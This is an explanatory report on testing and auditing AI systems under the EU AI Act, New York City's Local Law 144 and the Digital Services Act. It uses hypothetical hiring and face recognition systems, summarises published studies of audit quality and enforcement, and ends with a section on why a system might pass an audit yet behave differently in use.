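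Many firms could learn to run the same test on hiring tools, so a supervisor could try the whole Gujarat package there and compare it with the existing market. Random assignment is less practical for the largest AI developers because so few evaluators are qualified. Such a developer could instead pay several years' fees into an independent account and give up the right to dismiss its evaluator before the term ends. Either arrangement could begin as a pilot, with back-checks on audits inside and outside the pilot to show whether the reports become more accurate.

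## Does EU law require anyone to test the running system?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them, but it seldom requires anyone else to run them. Article 43 sets out which assessment a system needs before it is sold in the EU and who carries it out. A notified body must run its own tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, and most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, don't involve a notified body. Public authorities can test systems in use, but they usually don't have to.

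### Which procedure applies to which system

The procedure depends mainly on why the Act classes a system as high-risk. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, the main routes are these:

| System | Assessment before sale | Does an outside body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses listed in Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
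| Biometric systems whose providers fully apply EU standards | Internal control or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Yes |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually |
| AI in machinery | The machinery law's procedure alone | It depends on the machine |

European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. If there are none, the Commission can issue "common specifications". While neither exists, a provider of face recognition software needs a notified body. If a standard comes with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

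Providers can normally pick any notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority, which monitors products on sale, takes the notified body's place. A system can also fit two rows of the table. For example, a medical device that reads emotions from patients' faces is both a product and a listed biometric use, and the medical device procedure applies.

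### The CV tool: the provider checks itself

No outside body has to assess the CV tool before employers start using it. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, assess from the technical documentation whether the tool complies, and verify that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. These checks cover documents and procedures, and the provider can complete them without running the tool.

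Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the signed test reports go into the technical documentation. If the provider set a limit of five points on the gap in average score between CVs with and without a career break, and found a gap of three, it could declare that the tool passed. Annex VI doesn't require the provider to repeat the test at an employer with a cutoff of 85, or to show the report to an outsider before sale.

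The self-assessment also happens only once. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the surveillance that follows an Annex VII assessment, so nobody later checks whether the provider still tests each release.

Some providers can avoid even this check. A listed system doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, but a tool that scores applicants shouldn't be, because the scores influence who gets an interview. The provider decides this itself, but it must write down its reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them.

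According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited the role of outside certifiers for systems unrelated to product safety, at least in an initial phase, because certifiers' experience is mostly in product safety. The Commission can later extend Annex VII's outside assessment to hiring systems without a new law, though it must consider whether enough notified bodies are available. Starting with a limited role is reasonable given the risk of a shortage, but for now the only organisation required to look for unfairness before sale would lose money by finding it.

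### Annex VII, step by step

Annex VII gives an outside body much more to do. The steps below come from the European Commission's *Annex VII*:

| Point | What the notified body does | What it touches | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Assesses the quality management system | Papers and organisation | Yes |
| 4.3 | Examines the technical documentation | Papers | Yes |
| 4.3 | Gets full access to training, validation and testing data | Data | Only where relevant and necessary |
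| 4.4 | Asks the provider for more evidence or more tests | Papers or system | No |
| 4.4 | Runs its own tests | System | Only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
| 4.5 | Gets access to the trained model and its parameters | System | No, and only as a last resort |
| 4.7 | Assesses changes that could affect compliance | Mostly papers | Yes |
| 5 | Audits the quality management system periodically | Papers and organisation | Yes |
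| 5.3 | Tests the system again during those audits | System | No |

Suppose a company wants to sell a face recognition system that looks for banned fans at stadium gates. Its test report gives a false match rate of 0.1%, so the system would wrongly flag about 40 people in a crowd of 40,000. The notified body can ask for the test photos under point 4.3, and it notices that the company took all of them in good light. It then tells the company, under point 4.4, to repeat the test with pictures taken on a rainy evening. The rate rises to 0.5%, so the system would wrongly flag about 200 people in the same crowd. If the company refuses or does the test badly, the notified body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate".

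The annex requires the body to run the system only if the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests. A less careful body might accept tests that used photos taken in good light. It would then have no duty to test anything and could issue a certificate without having seen the system recognise a face.

The rules on access to the model are stricter. The body must exhaust all other reasonable means of checking compliance before making a reasoned request for access. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. The body will probably do most of its own tests by sending inputs to the system and looking at the results. This should be enough to measure false matches, but it is less suited to finding out why the system confuses certain faces or whether a small change in the input would make it fail.

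Even a thorough body tests the system before any stadium has installed it. Later the body can enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but the annex doesn't mention customers' premises. If a stadium mounts its cameras too high, it might get three times as many false matches as expected from the tests. The body would learn of this only from the provider or from tests it chose to run during a periodic audit, and the annex doesn't set how often those audits happen.

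The certificate could help the stadium. It must identify the system, list any conditions for its validity and contain the information needed to control the system in use. A notified body could therefore certify the face recognition system only for cameras below a certain height. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the draft European standard prEN 18285 is meant to make notified bodies' assessments more consistent by specifying the evidence needed for each requirement. If the final version lists a test by the notified body as normal evidence, such tests could become routine without a change in the law.

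For a few systems, the Commission chooses the notified body, not the provider. The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for "conformity assessments and tests" of high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and either run on a general-purpose model from the same company or form part of a very large online platform. The Commission has to entrust the work to notified bodies, and it can immediately withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. Auditors were also assigned in the Gujarat pollution trial, but under the Act the provider still pays the body directly.

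### What the German accreditors found

For AI in products, the 2024 version of the AI Act relied on the procedures already in each product law. EU product laws mostly build these procedures from a common set of modules, lettered A to H. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body, recorded which procedures a manufacturer may choose for each kind of product. They found that every module is available for at least one kind of product. Annex VII largely mirrors module H1, in which a notified body examines both the design and the quality system, but only the laws on lifts and cableways offer H1.

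Several of the other modules don't cover the manufacturer's organisation. In module G, for example, a notified body examines one finished product. If a lift uses a camera to control when the doors may close, the body can put a child-sized dummy in the doorway to test whether the doors stay open. Under the 2024 text, it didn't have to ask how the manufacturer checks software updates. An update six months later could make the camera miss small children, and the earlier test would not detect the fault.

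Jacobs and colleagues also found that some dangerous products fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. Medical device law exempts custom-made devices from this assessment, even in its highest risk class, unless they are implants in that class. Software made to order for one patient could therefore advise doctors on a treatment where a mistake might be fatal, without having to be assessed by a notified body or meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design and suspect that nobody intended it.

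Legislators decided which products need an outside assessment mostly before anyone put AI into them. A product that was safe enough for self-assessment in 2014 may be more dangerous once a model controls it. The machinery law requires an outside assessment when a machine's safety depends on machine learning whose behaviour evolves, but most other product laws have no such rule.

The mapping shows what the law permits, but not how often manufacturers pick the lighter procedures or whether the products they assess that way are less safe. Accreditation bodies also gain work when more products need outside assessment, though anyone can check the mapping against the laws.

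### What the new Article 43(3) fixes

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to close the gap in lifts and similar products by requiring an assessment of the quality management system. But it also proposed to delete the sentence that applied points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this deletion would create the opposite gap. Where a product law allowed module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, a notified body could approve the organisation without ever assessing the AI system.

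For example, the law on recreational craft allows module H for large yachts. Suppose a yacht has an AI autopilot that steers around obstacles. Under the proposal, a notified body could have read the shipbuilder's test procedures and checked that staff followed them, without having to find out whether the autopilot detects a kayak.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, adopted in July 2026, avoids this by requiring both. In addition to the product law's own procedure, it now applies point 3 of Annex VII (the quality management system), points 4.3 to 4.5 (documentation, data, tests and model) and point 5 (surveillance). It also keeps the old text's rule that if a system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

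For the lift, the notified body must now examine how the manufacturer handles updates and carry out periodic audits. For the yacht, the notified body must examine the autopilot's technical documentation and run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the shipbuilder's. To save work, manufacturers can cover the AI Act's quality requirements in the quality system that their product law already requires.

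### What it leaves open

Under the new text, the notified body's own tests remain conditional, as they are for the face recognition system. If the body is satisfied with the shipbuilder's report on kayaks, it doesn't have to run the autopilot itself.

Its list of points also omits point 4.7, under which the body assesses changes to the AI system. This may not matter for many products, because the product law has its own rules on changes, as medical device law does. The wording of point 5 is more awkward. It allows extra tests of systems "for which a Union technical documentation assessment certificate was issued", but the paragraph of Annex VII that creates this certificate isn't among those that apply to products. On a literal reading, the power to test again during an audit might not cover the scan program or the lift. The legislators probably didn't intend that, since they would then have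 had little reason to apply the whole of point 5 to products, but a manufacturer could still raise the argument to refuse a test.

Custom-made medical devices remain outside the definition of high-risk AI in products. The July regulation mainly narrowed that definition. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

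Manufacturers can still assess their own products where a product law allows it, and toys are the clearest case. Under the 2009 toy directive, a manufacturer that follows the harmonised standards checks its own product, and one that doesn't needs a notified body. It had been unclear whether a toy that qualified for self-assessment counted as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it should, and the new wording fits their view because it separates a product's classification from the manufacturer's choice of procedure. A toy with an AI safety component can therefore be high-risk and still be sold without an outside assessment. However, the manufacturer must also have followed standards that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI, so it can't use this option until such standards exist.

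Machinery is the largest exception, because Article 43(3) no longer covers it. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, including quality management and monitoring after sale, but its instructions don't cover the procedures for assessing machines. According to the mapping, the maker of a robot arm with self-learning safety functions can choose between an examination of the product and module H. Both gaps that Jacobs and colleagues described could therefore remain for machinery, although each machine would have to meet stricter written requirements.

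Notified bodies could also have less to assess. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including those on accuracy, data and quality management. The overall level of protection must not fall, so the extent of any limits depends largely on how strictly the Commission compares product rules, such as those for boats, with the Act's.

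### Duties after the sale

#### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, so that the provider can tell whether it still complies. This is the Act's most direct duty concerning how a system behaves in use, and it applies to the CV tool. Employers using the tool must monitor it as its instructions describe and inform the provider where relevant.

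How much this reveals depends on the provider's monitoring plan. A weak plan might only count complaints, which will be few because rejected applicants rarely learn their score. A better plan would collect two kinds of data from each employer every month: the pass rates at that employer's cutoff for applicants with and without a career break, and the average length of the CVs that reach the tool. The pass rates would show the disparity at a cutoff of 85, and the CV lengths would show that the old database drops everything after the second page. The provider could collect this data without access to the employer's premises, but the employer would have to agree to share it.

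The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for these plans. The July regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to their product, but makes it harder for supervisors to compare different providers' plans.

The plan is part of the technical documentation, so in an Annex VII assessment the notified body reads it and can check during later audits whether the provider follows it. For the CV tool, only the provider and the authorities can check this.

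#### Access and testing by the authorities

Market surveillance authorities have the strongest powers to test a system in use. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, providers must give them full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their task. Authorities can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

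The same article gives them the powers in the EU's general 2019 law on market surveillance, which lets authorities inspect without notice, obtain samples of a product under a false identity and take the samples apart. Article 74 also lets them use these powers remotely, and it extends the 2019 law from manufacturers and sellers to everyone covered by the AI Act, including deployers. An official could therefore probably sign up for the CV tool as an ordinary employer and send it 200 pairs of CVs without the provider knowing. The authority could also inspect the installation of the employer that has switched on the filter for employment gaps, which the auditors described so far would need permission to do.

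EU law gives authorities the power to test AI systems but doesn't set up a programme of tests. The 2019 law requires authorities to carry out checks on an adequate scale, but lets them rely on documents and do laboratory checks only where appropriate. An authority with three AI specialists and thousands of systems on its market will mostly read documents.

An authority has to arrange a test in one case. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation on a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't show whether somebody has broken the law, Article 77 allows the public body to request a test of the system, which the authority must organise within a reasonable time. This may become the most important testing rule in the Act for hiring tools. An applicant who suspects she was denied an interview because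 of a career break can't demand a test herself, but she can take her suspicion to an equality body, which can request one.

If the company that provides the CV tool also developed the general-purpose model behind it, the AI Office, not the national authority, supervises the company. According to EUR-Lex, the office can order the company to provide access to the system and explain it, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. National authorities generally still supervise the employers, so the officials who examine the model and the filter would work for different authorities and would have to share their findings.

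#### Reassessment after a substantial modification

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule applies even if the modified system stays with the customer who already uses it. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are exempt if the provider described them in advance in the technical documentation.

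A provider that releases a new version of the CV tool every three weeks will try to plan for as many changes as it can. This can be good practice, for example when the provider commits to retraining the model only on certain data and withholding any version with a score gap above five points. But a vaguely worded plan could cover almost any update. The provider makes the first judgement on whether a change is substantial and, under Annex VI, also carries out the new assessment. For the stadium system, the company must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment.

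An employer can also trigger the rule. If it retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it would probably become the provider of the modified system and have to assess it. Once the duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027, the original provider will have to help in such cases by providing documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving the technical access needed for testing.

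Most of what employers do falls well short of that. Raising the cutoff score from 60 to 85, for example, may change who gets an interview more than a year of software updates would. But the employer is still using the tool as the provider intended, so neither the employer nor the provider has to assess it again.

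## What have legally required audits examined in practice?

Two laws already require independent audits of algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms, including their systems for choosing which posts and videos people see. Researchers have studied the New York audits in detail, so most of the evidence comes from them.

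Since July 2023, New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has barred New York employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must test the tool for disparate impact, meaning worse results for people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity. The law lets auditors examine more than that, but in the published audits they rarely do.

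### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule of thumb.

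When a tool gives scores, as the CV tool does, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92, which is close to equal. An employer with many applicants may interview only the top tenth, however. If the top tenth contains 120 men and 80 women, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.08/0.12, or about 0.67. The audit would still report 0.92, because the rules base the calculation on the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses.

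The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. An auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants, or people with a career break, unless the effect appears as a difference between sexes or racial groups.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer can post an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with unfair tools, and that employers would choose fairer tools to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

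### Who may do the audit

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and anyone with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't accredit or register auditors. One person who commented on the draft rules, on the city's page DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, argued that auditors in this new market ought to be regulated too. (DCWP is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.)

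The city's rules also leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Few firms have made these decisions so far. Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 auditors had conducted the audits they studied, and that three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

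### Whose data goes into the calculation

An auditor in New York can audit a tool without running it, usually by analysing historical data on real applicants and the scores or results the tool gave them. In principle, this is good evidence of how the deployed tool behaves, because it reflects the live version, the people who actually applied, and any changes the employer's old database made to their CVs.

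However, an employer can rely on data that comes mostly from other employers. The rules let an auditor pool records from several users of the same tool, as long as the employer contributes its own records or hasn't used the tool yet. Suppose the pool for the CV tool holds 100,000 applicants, and 500 of them come from the employer whose database cuts off the second page. Even if the missing pages badly hurt women's chances at that employer, its 500 records would hardly change the result. The employer could then post an accurate audit that shows almost nothing about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

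Some audits posted by different companies contained identical results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to draw on some of the same analyses. Pooling data across employers, which is legal, could explain this, but none of the four audits made the overlap clear.

If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use "test data", which the rules define only as data that isn't historical. About 16% of the audit reports used it. Carefully designed test data can be very informative, as with the 200 pairs of CVs. But in some of these audits, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores come out about equal for every group, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't find bias.

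### What the published audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparing men with women overall.

These figures leave out many applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits the unknowns far outnumbered everyone else. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had:

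selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

In the example above, the tool selected 40 of the 100 women who applied. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the selection rate for women would be 27% (40/150) if the tool rejected all 50 and 60% (90/150) if it selected them all. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, instead of the 0.8 in the report.

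On this basis, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case that assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share would fall to 28%. So there are probably some violations of the four-fifths rule that don't show up because of the missing data, but nobody can say how many.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows an auditor to exclude any category with less than 2% of the data, so small groups can be missing from the results entirely. There is a decent statistical reason for this, since a ratio based on six people is mostly noise. But the same groups are often left out, such as Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants, and pooling more data doesn't help if their share stays below 2%.

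Audits also often lacked basic facts about the tool. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of audits, although the law requires it, or the type of job the tool was used for in 62%. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's.

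### Why so few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

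The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Most importantly, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers could use the same CV tool with the same cutoff, and one could avoid the audit by stating that its recruiters give more weight to the cover letter, which outsiders can't check.

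Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance," meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they asked employers about it, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

The audits that employers did post looked favourable. Of 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to post a low ratio, because it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while the fine for posting nothing is at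 most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues contains more unfavorable results, but the two studies' findings differ less than they seem to. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so half of the audits can include a low ratio even when only a small share of all ratios are low. Neither study can show what the unpublished audits found.

### How the city checked the audits

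In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task when the law passed, and had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

Six months later the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. DCWP had an official workbook for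 such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither.

The small number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because of limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set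 up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the three main auditors, which would probably gain work from stricter enforcement.)

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did. Either way, DCWP doesn't need special powers to read audits that employers have posted on their own websites.

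#### What has changed since

The agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes the administration's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

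All this makes stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but the agency has other priorities, including subscription traps and hidden fees. The required calculation hasn't changed. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which might eventually lead to a better test.

At least one state has borrowed from New York's Local Law 144 but dropped its central requirement, the audit. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, instead requires employers to tell people about their tools. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that Connecticut courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers some reason to test their tools, and they can choose a more useful test than the impact ratio at the median.

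### Audits of very large platforms

The EU's audits are far broader. Article 37 of the DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor checks dozens of duties, some easy to verify, such as whether users can report illegal content, and others very hard, such as whether the platform has properly assessed and reduced the risks its recommendation system poses to children or elections.

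The rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have technical competence and expertise in managing risks, and the platform must give it access to all relevant data and premises. As in New York, though, no public authority accredits these auditors, and each platform picks its own.

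In a delegated regulation of October 2023, the Commission required audits to provide "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. This is more demanding than limited assurance, where an auditor says only that nothing it saw suggested a problem. Under the regulation, auditors can use measurements and experiments on algorithmic systems, but they choose their methods for each duty after analysing the risk of a wrong conclusion.

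Auditors can check compliance with the same duty with or without observing what the system does. For the duty to protect children from harmful recommendations, one auditor could set up accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds, use them to watch videos for a week, and record what the system suggests next. Another could interview the platform's safety team and check that it followed its own testing procedure.

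For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion has to explain why, which is sensible because it lets an auditor without enough evidence say so instead of giving a pass.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired the consultancy FTI, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which also audits hiring tools in New York. Some auditors understandably declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission had the most doubts about and was already investigating, so readers learned the least about those duties.

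The auditors also had few outside benchmarks. The DSA doesn't define how many harmful videos a recommendation system may show a teenager, or how thorough a risk assessment has to be. The delegated regulation requires platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, so an auditor without a better standard may end up checking the platform against the platform's own targets. The same problem arises in Illinois, where AI developers will choose the thresholds that their auditors check. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that laws on both sides of the Atlantic demand audits but often don't make clear what auditing an AI system means.

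The Commission runs its own investigations and isn't bound by a favorable audit report. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. That investigation had begun two years earlier, before the first audits came out. The Commission can therefore get information about platforms without relying on their auditors, an ability DCWP mostly lacked for hiring tools.

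### How mature are audits of whole systems?

Auditors might do better work if they had an established method for testing a system as people use it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review published in August 2026, suggests that the research literature doesn't offer much of one yet. The review looked for "system integration audits", which examine how an AI model works with other components, other systems and its surroundings. For the CV tool, such an audit might check whether the database passes on the whole CV, or how recruiters use the scores.

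Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with this kind of audit. Of those, 38 (65.5%) proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one. At most two (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. Seven of the 58 concerned hiring.

Even papers about whole systems often measured only the model. One team claimed to audit systems for recognising skin cancer, but its measures, such as the share of cancers the software detected, described only the model. Compatibility between components, an issue similar to the problem with the CV tool's database, came up in about one document in ten.

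Lack of access limited what many of these audits could cover. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, and Davis and colleagues think this may be because company insiders are the ones with access to the data and the model. Only a quarter discussed involving outside vendors, although a single system may combine parts from several companies. In hiring, for example, researchers who audited the company Pymetrics could cover only one product because they couldn't get access to its other tools.

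Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, so their review omits nearly two years of fast-moving work. It also leaves out the texts of ISO and IEEE standards. Because academic databases contain few of the audits that companies pay for, the review is better evidence about research than about commercial practice. Still, a supervisor who wants to require a standard test of systems in use would have found little to copy in the literature it covers.

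### Separating the causes of weak results

Much of the weakness in New York's audits comes from the law, which requires too narrow a test. Even an excellent auditor with full access to the CV tool and every employer's records could meet the law's requirements just by reporting how many men and women scored above the median. That wouldn't show what happens to women in the top tenth, or to applicants over 50. Approving auditors more carefully wouldn't fix this; legislators would have to add more groups, and the rules would have to use the employer's real cutoff instead of the median.

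The auditors themselves were responsible for other faults, most of which DCWP could have found by reading the audits and checking the arithmetic. An impact ratio can't be above 1 if the auditor follows the definition, because the divisor is the highest rate of any group. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants printed next to it. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and none of its published audits recorded a failure. The auditors' dependence on their clients may have encouraged some of these faults, but carelessness and unclear rules would produce many of the same errors.

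Poor access also weakens audits. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data and software. New York regulates employers because it has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. An auditor with the employer's records could calculate that women get interviews at 0.67 times the rate of men, but might not be able to find out whether the cause is the model, a filter or the old database, in which case the employer wouldn't know what to fix.

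Giving auditors more access wouldn't solve the problem of missing demographic data, because many applicants don't state their race or sex, so the vendor doesn't have the information either. Auditors can avoid this problem by using paired CVs, because they decide what each CV reveals about the applicant. New York's rules would allow paired CVs in the required audit only as test data, which auditors may use when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. An auditor could always add such a test voluntarily.

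Auditors under the DSA have a broad task and a legal right to data, while New York's auditors have neither. But DSA auditors still have few agreed benchmarks, and the law doesn't set up a routine for someone to repeat part of their work.

For New York, better supervision is probably the quickest improvement, since one trained person could read a year's few dozen audits in a few weeks. But as long as employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, stricter checks on posted audits could backfire by giving them another reason not to post one. DCWP would therefore also need to question employers that use these tools and have posted nothing. To do that, it would have to look for violations without waiting for complaints, which is one of the recommendations it turned down.

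## How can a system pass its audit and behave differently in use?

The CV tool can pass an honest audit and still treat applicants differently at the employers who use it than it did in the audit. The auditor may have missed part of the system by accident, the system may have drifted since the audit, or the provider may have deliberately shown the auditor something better than customers get. The cause matters to a supervisor because one run of the live system would expose most accidental omissions, while detecting drift requires repeated checks and detecting intent requires evidence that the provider doesn't control.

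### Accidents

A design document can describe features that the finished system lacks. The CV tool's risk file might state that the software removes all dates before it scores a CV, so that the model can't detect a career break. But the engineers may have planned this step, dropped it to meet a deadline and never corrected the file. An auditor who only reads documents would then credit the provider with a safeguard that doesn't exist, although nobody lied to her.

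The audited version may also not be the one in use. If the provider issues a release every three weeks and an audit takes nine weeks, the finished report describes a version three releases old. Some employers install each release at once and others wait for months, so several versions may be in use at the same time.

Real applicants can differ from those in the test set. Some of the best evidence that such differences matter comes from medicine. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and measured an AUROC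 of only 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The CV tool could likewise perform worse in use than in its audit if the auditor wrote test CVs for office workers and a hospital then used the tool to hire nurses.

Auditors can also test one component without testing the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system. They compare this with aviation, where auditors must test at the level at which a fault would occur. Even in aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing changed the control software without an adequate review of how it fitted into the rest of the aircraft. Pilots also lacked the training to counter the software's errors.

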